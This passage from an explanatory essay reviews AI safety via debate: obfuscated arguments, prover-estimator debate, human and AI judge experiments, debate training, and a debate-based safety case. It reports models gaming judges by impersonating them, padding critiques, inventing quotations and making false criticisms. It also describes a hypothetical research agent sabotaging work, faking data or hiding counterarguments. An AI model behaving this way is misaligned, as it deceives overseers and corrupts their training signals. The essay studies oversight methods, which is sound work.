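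Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known to be the product of smaller numbers, though nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has none. The debater picks a number X and makes two statements, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one statement is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would make a real debate fail, because a judge could learn that factoring a number is much harder than proving that it has factors. In their physics debates, they found no such difference between honest and dishonest arguments.

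This method works for many subjects. The dishonest debater chooses a claim that would support its answer and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It then defends that claim with another of the same kind, and so on. Eventually it has made many plausible statements, some of which are false, but it does not know which ones.

If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, checking ten steps at random finds it only 1 per cent of the time. The judge also can't reject every argument in which a debater suspects a hidden flaw, because a dishonest debater can claim to suspect one in a long honest argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate might let people verify arguments too long for them to understand unaided, but that those arguments may still have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

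Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, replied with a protocol that doesn't require the opponent to find the flaw. One model, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims, and a second model, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover then picks one claim and must say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

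If even the prover can't locate a flaw it has hidden, it can't reliably tell which of the estimator's probabilities are wrong. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that an estimator with similar computing power can choose probabilities that leave the prover guessing no better than chance, so the prover's expected reward for lying is close to zero. An honest prover can still win against a dishonest estimator by following the false probabilities to a claim that a person can judge.

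The second result holds only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. An argument in which 100 independent steps must all be right isn't stable. If each step has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the whole argument has a 90 per cent chance, but at 99 per cent per step this falls to 37 per cent. An argument supported by five independent pieces of evidence, any three of which would be enough, is much more stable. If the reliability of each piece drops from 90 to 89 per cent, the reliability of the conclusion drops only from 99.1 to 98.9 per cent.

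Without stability, the protocol still discourages lying but may give no answer. In a comment on the proposal, Barnes praised the technical work but said that it shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of the problem and that the protocol doesn't solve the original physics examples. Her objection seems right, because Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open how often important questions have stable arguments. But the protocol could still be useful if research decisions usually rest on several independent pieces of evidence, even though it fails on long chains of reasoning.

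### Experiments with judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises early experiments on debate, which gave mixed results. Short debates about long reading passages didn't make judges more accurate. Debate did help in later experiments in which the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the debaters had no such advantage, judges who read a debate didn't consistently do better than judges who answered directly. This is a serious limitation, because an expert model's advantage often comes from understanding the evidence better than the judge does, not from having more of it.

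Carro and colleagues tested debate without hidden texts, on ten little-known scientific and technological topics such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, each in three turns of at most 100 words. Human judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic.

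Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with the debate. In a comparison group, a single model argued for one of the two statements and the judge could ask it questions. Accuracy in that group did not really change, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. So the debate helped people correct mistaken beliefs, while hearing only one side didn't.

But judgements that are right 57.6 per cent of the time are a poor basis for training. That final accuracy comes from 53 right answers out of 92, with a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it might be no better than guessing. If errors were random, each label would carry less than 0.02 bits of information, about a tenth as much as a label from a judge who is right 75 per cent of the time.

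Grouping the judges' answers and giving confident judges more weight raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further. Keeping only the answers from judges who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 raised accuracy in the pooled groups from 61.3 to 75 per cent. However, this left only 28 per cent of the answers, so the researchers would need to collect more than three times as many answers for each usable label.

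Language models benefited less as judges. With no instruction about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79 per cent, a drop that may be due to chance. A small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Results from AI judges therefore can't replace trials with people.

### Training models with debate

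These experiments tested finished models. Training is a harder test because it gives debaters many chances to discover which false claims a judge accepts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate training at Google DeepMind on competition-style maths problems. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results.

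In the ordinary set-up, the policy wrote a solution and the judge decided whether it was right. In the debate set-up, the policy also played a critic that attacked the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution, so if six votes favoured the solution, it earned 0.75 and the critique earned 0.25.

| Training reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
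| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The more important difference came later in training, when the reward with the judge alone kept rising while accuracy fell. About 30 per cent of the way through that training, roughly 90 per cent of the solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or another participant. With the critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. That stability matters for tasks without an answer key, because developers can't see when accuracy peaks and so don't know when to stop training.

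The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words solved this, but they prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake in full. When the researchers weakened the judge by not letting it reason before giving a verdict, the critic invented quotations from the solution. The weakened judge became more reliable when the policy could reply to the critique, and accuracy nearly matched that of training with the normal judge and one critique.

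Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, debate training will teach debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Another 2026 project, by Wells and colleagues, also trained models to debate maths problems. Its solutions became more accurate, but its critic learned to fool the judge with false criticisms. Debate took more training steps to reach its peak in the DeepMind experiment, so it used more computation, and no person judged any of the debates. Researchers have not yet tested whether debate would save human time on research plans or medical advice.

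The benefit may also shrink as models improve. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* treats oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. Of the four games it tested, debate gave the overseer the highest success rate for a given difference in ability, but the rate fell in all four as that difference grew.

### What a safety argument based on debate needs

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what developers would have to show before relying on debate to train an AI. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking data. A typical task would take a person 5 to 15 days, so checking the agent's work by repeating it would cancel most of the benefit of using the agent. They propose training the agent through debate to give honest answers, but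 their argument depends on several conditions.

The debater has to explore well enough during training, because a reward can only strengthen behaviour that it tries. If it never uses a certain powerful counterargument, perhaps to hide it from people, training can't reinforce that counterargument. The debate may then appear to have settled on honest answers only because the opposition is weak. Buhl and colleagues suggest training one debater further while the other stays fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, this is evidence that the fixed debater wasn't avoiding better strategies during its own training. They concede that nobody yet knows how to guarantee good exploration.

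Debate also requires sound human judgement. Random mistakes should average out over many debates, but a debater can exploit any mistake that people make consistently. The plan also uses a model to imitate the human judge, so developers would need evidence that people judge well and that the model imitates them accurately. They could test people on maths problems with known answers, though good judgement in maths may not carry over to research strategy.

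Finally, the setting has to tolerate some errors, because debate training can at best make them rare. In the proposed set-up, the agent works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, sends out a research paper, and loses its memory when the developers reset the data centre. If it takes 1,000 actions and 0.5 per cent are harmful on average, it will take about five harmful actions. That is acceptable if successful sabotage would take 50, but not if it would take one. Developers have to assume the worst about each error, since they don't know which ones the training has missed.

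The argument also needs a debate protocol that obfuscated arguments can't defeat. Buhl and colleagues hoped prover-estimator debate would provide one, but they don't consider the overall argument strong with current techniques. Under their plan, debate training also continues while the agent is in use, because its behaviour could change when it is given new kinds of task. People would therefore have to keep checking the imitation judge for as long as the agent does research.
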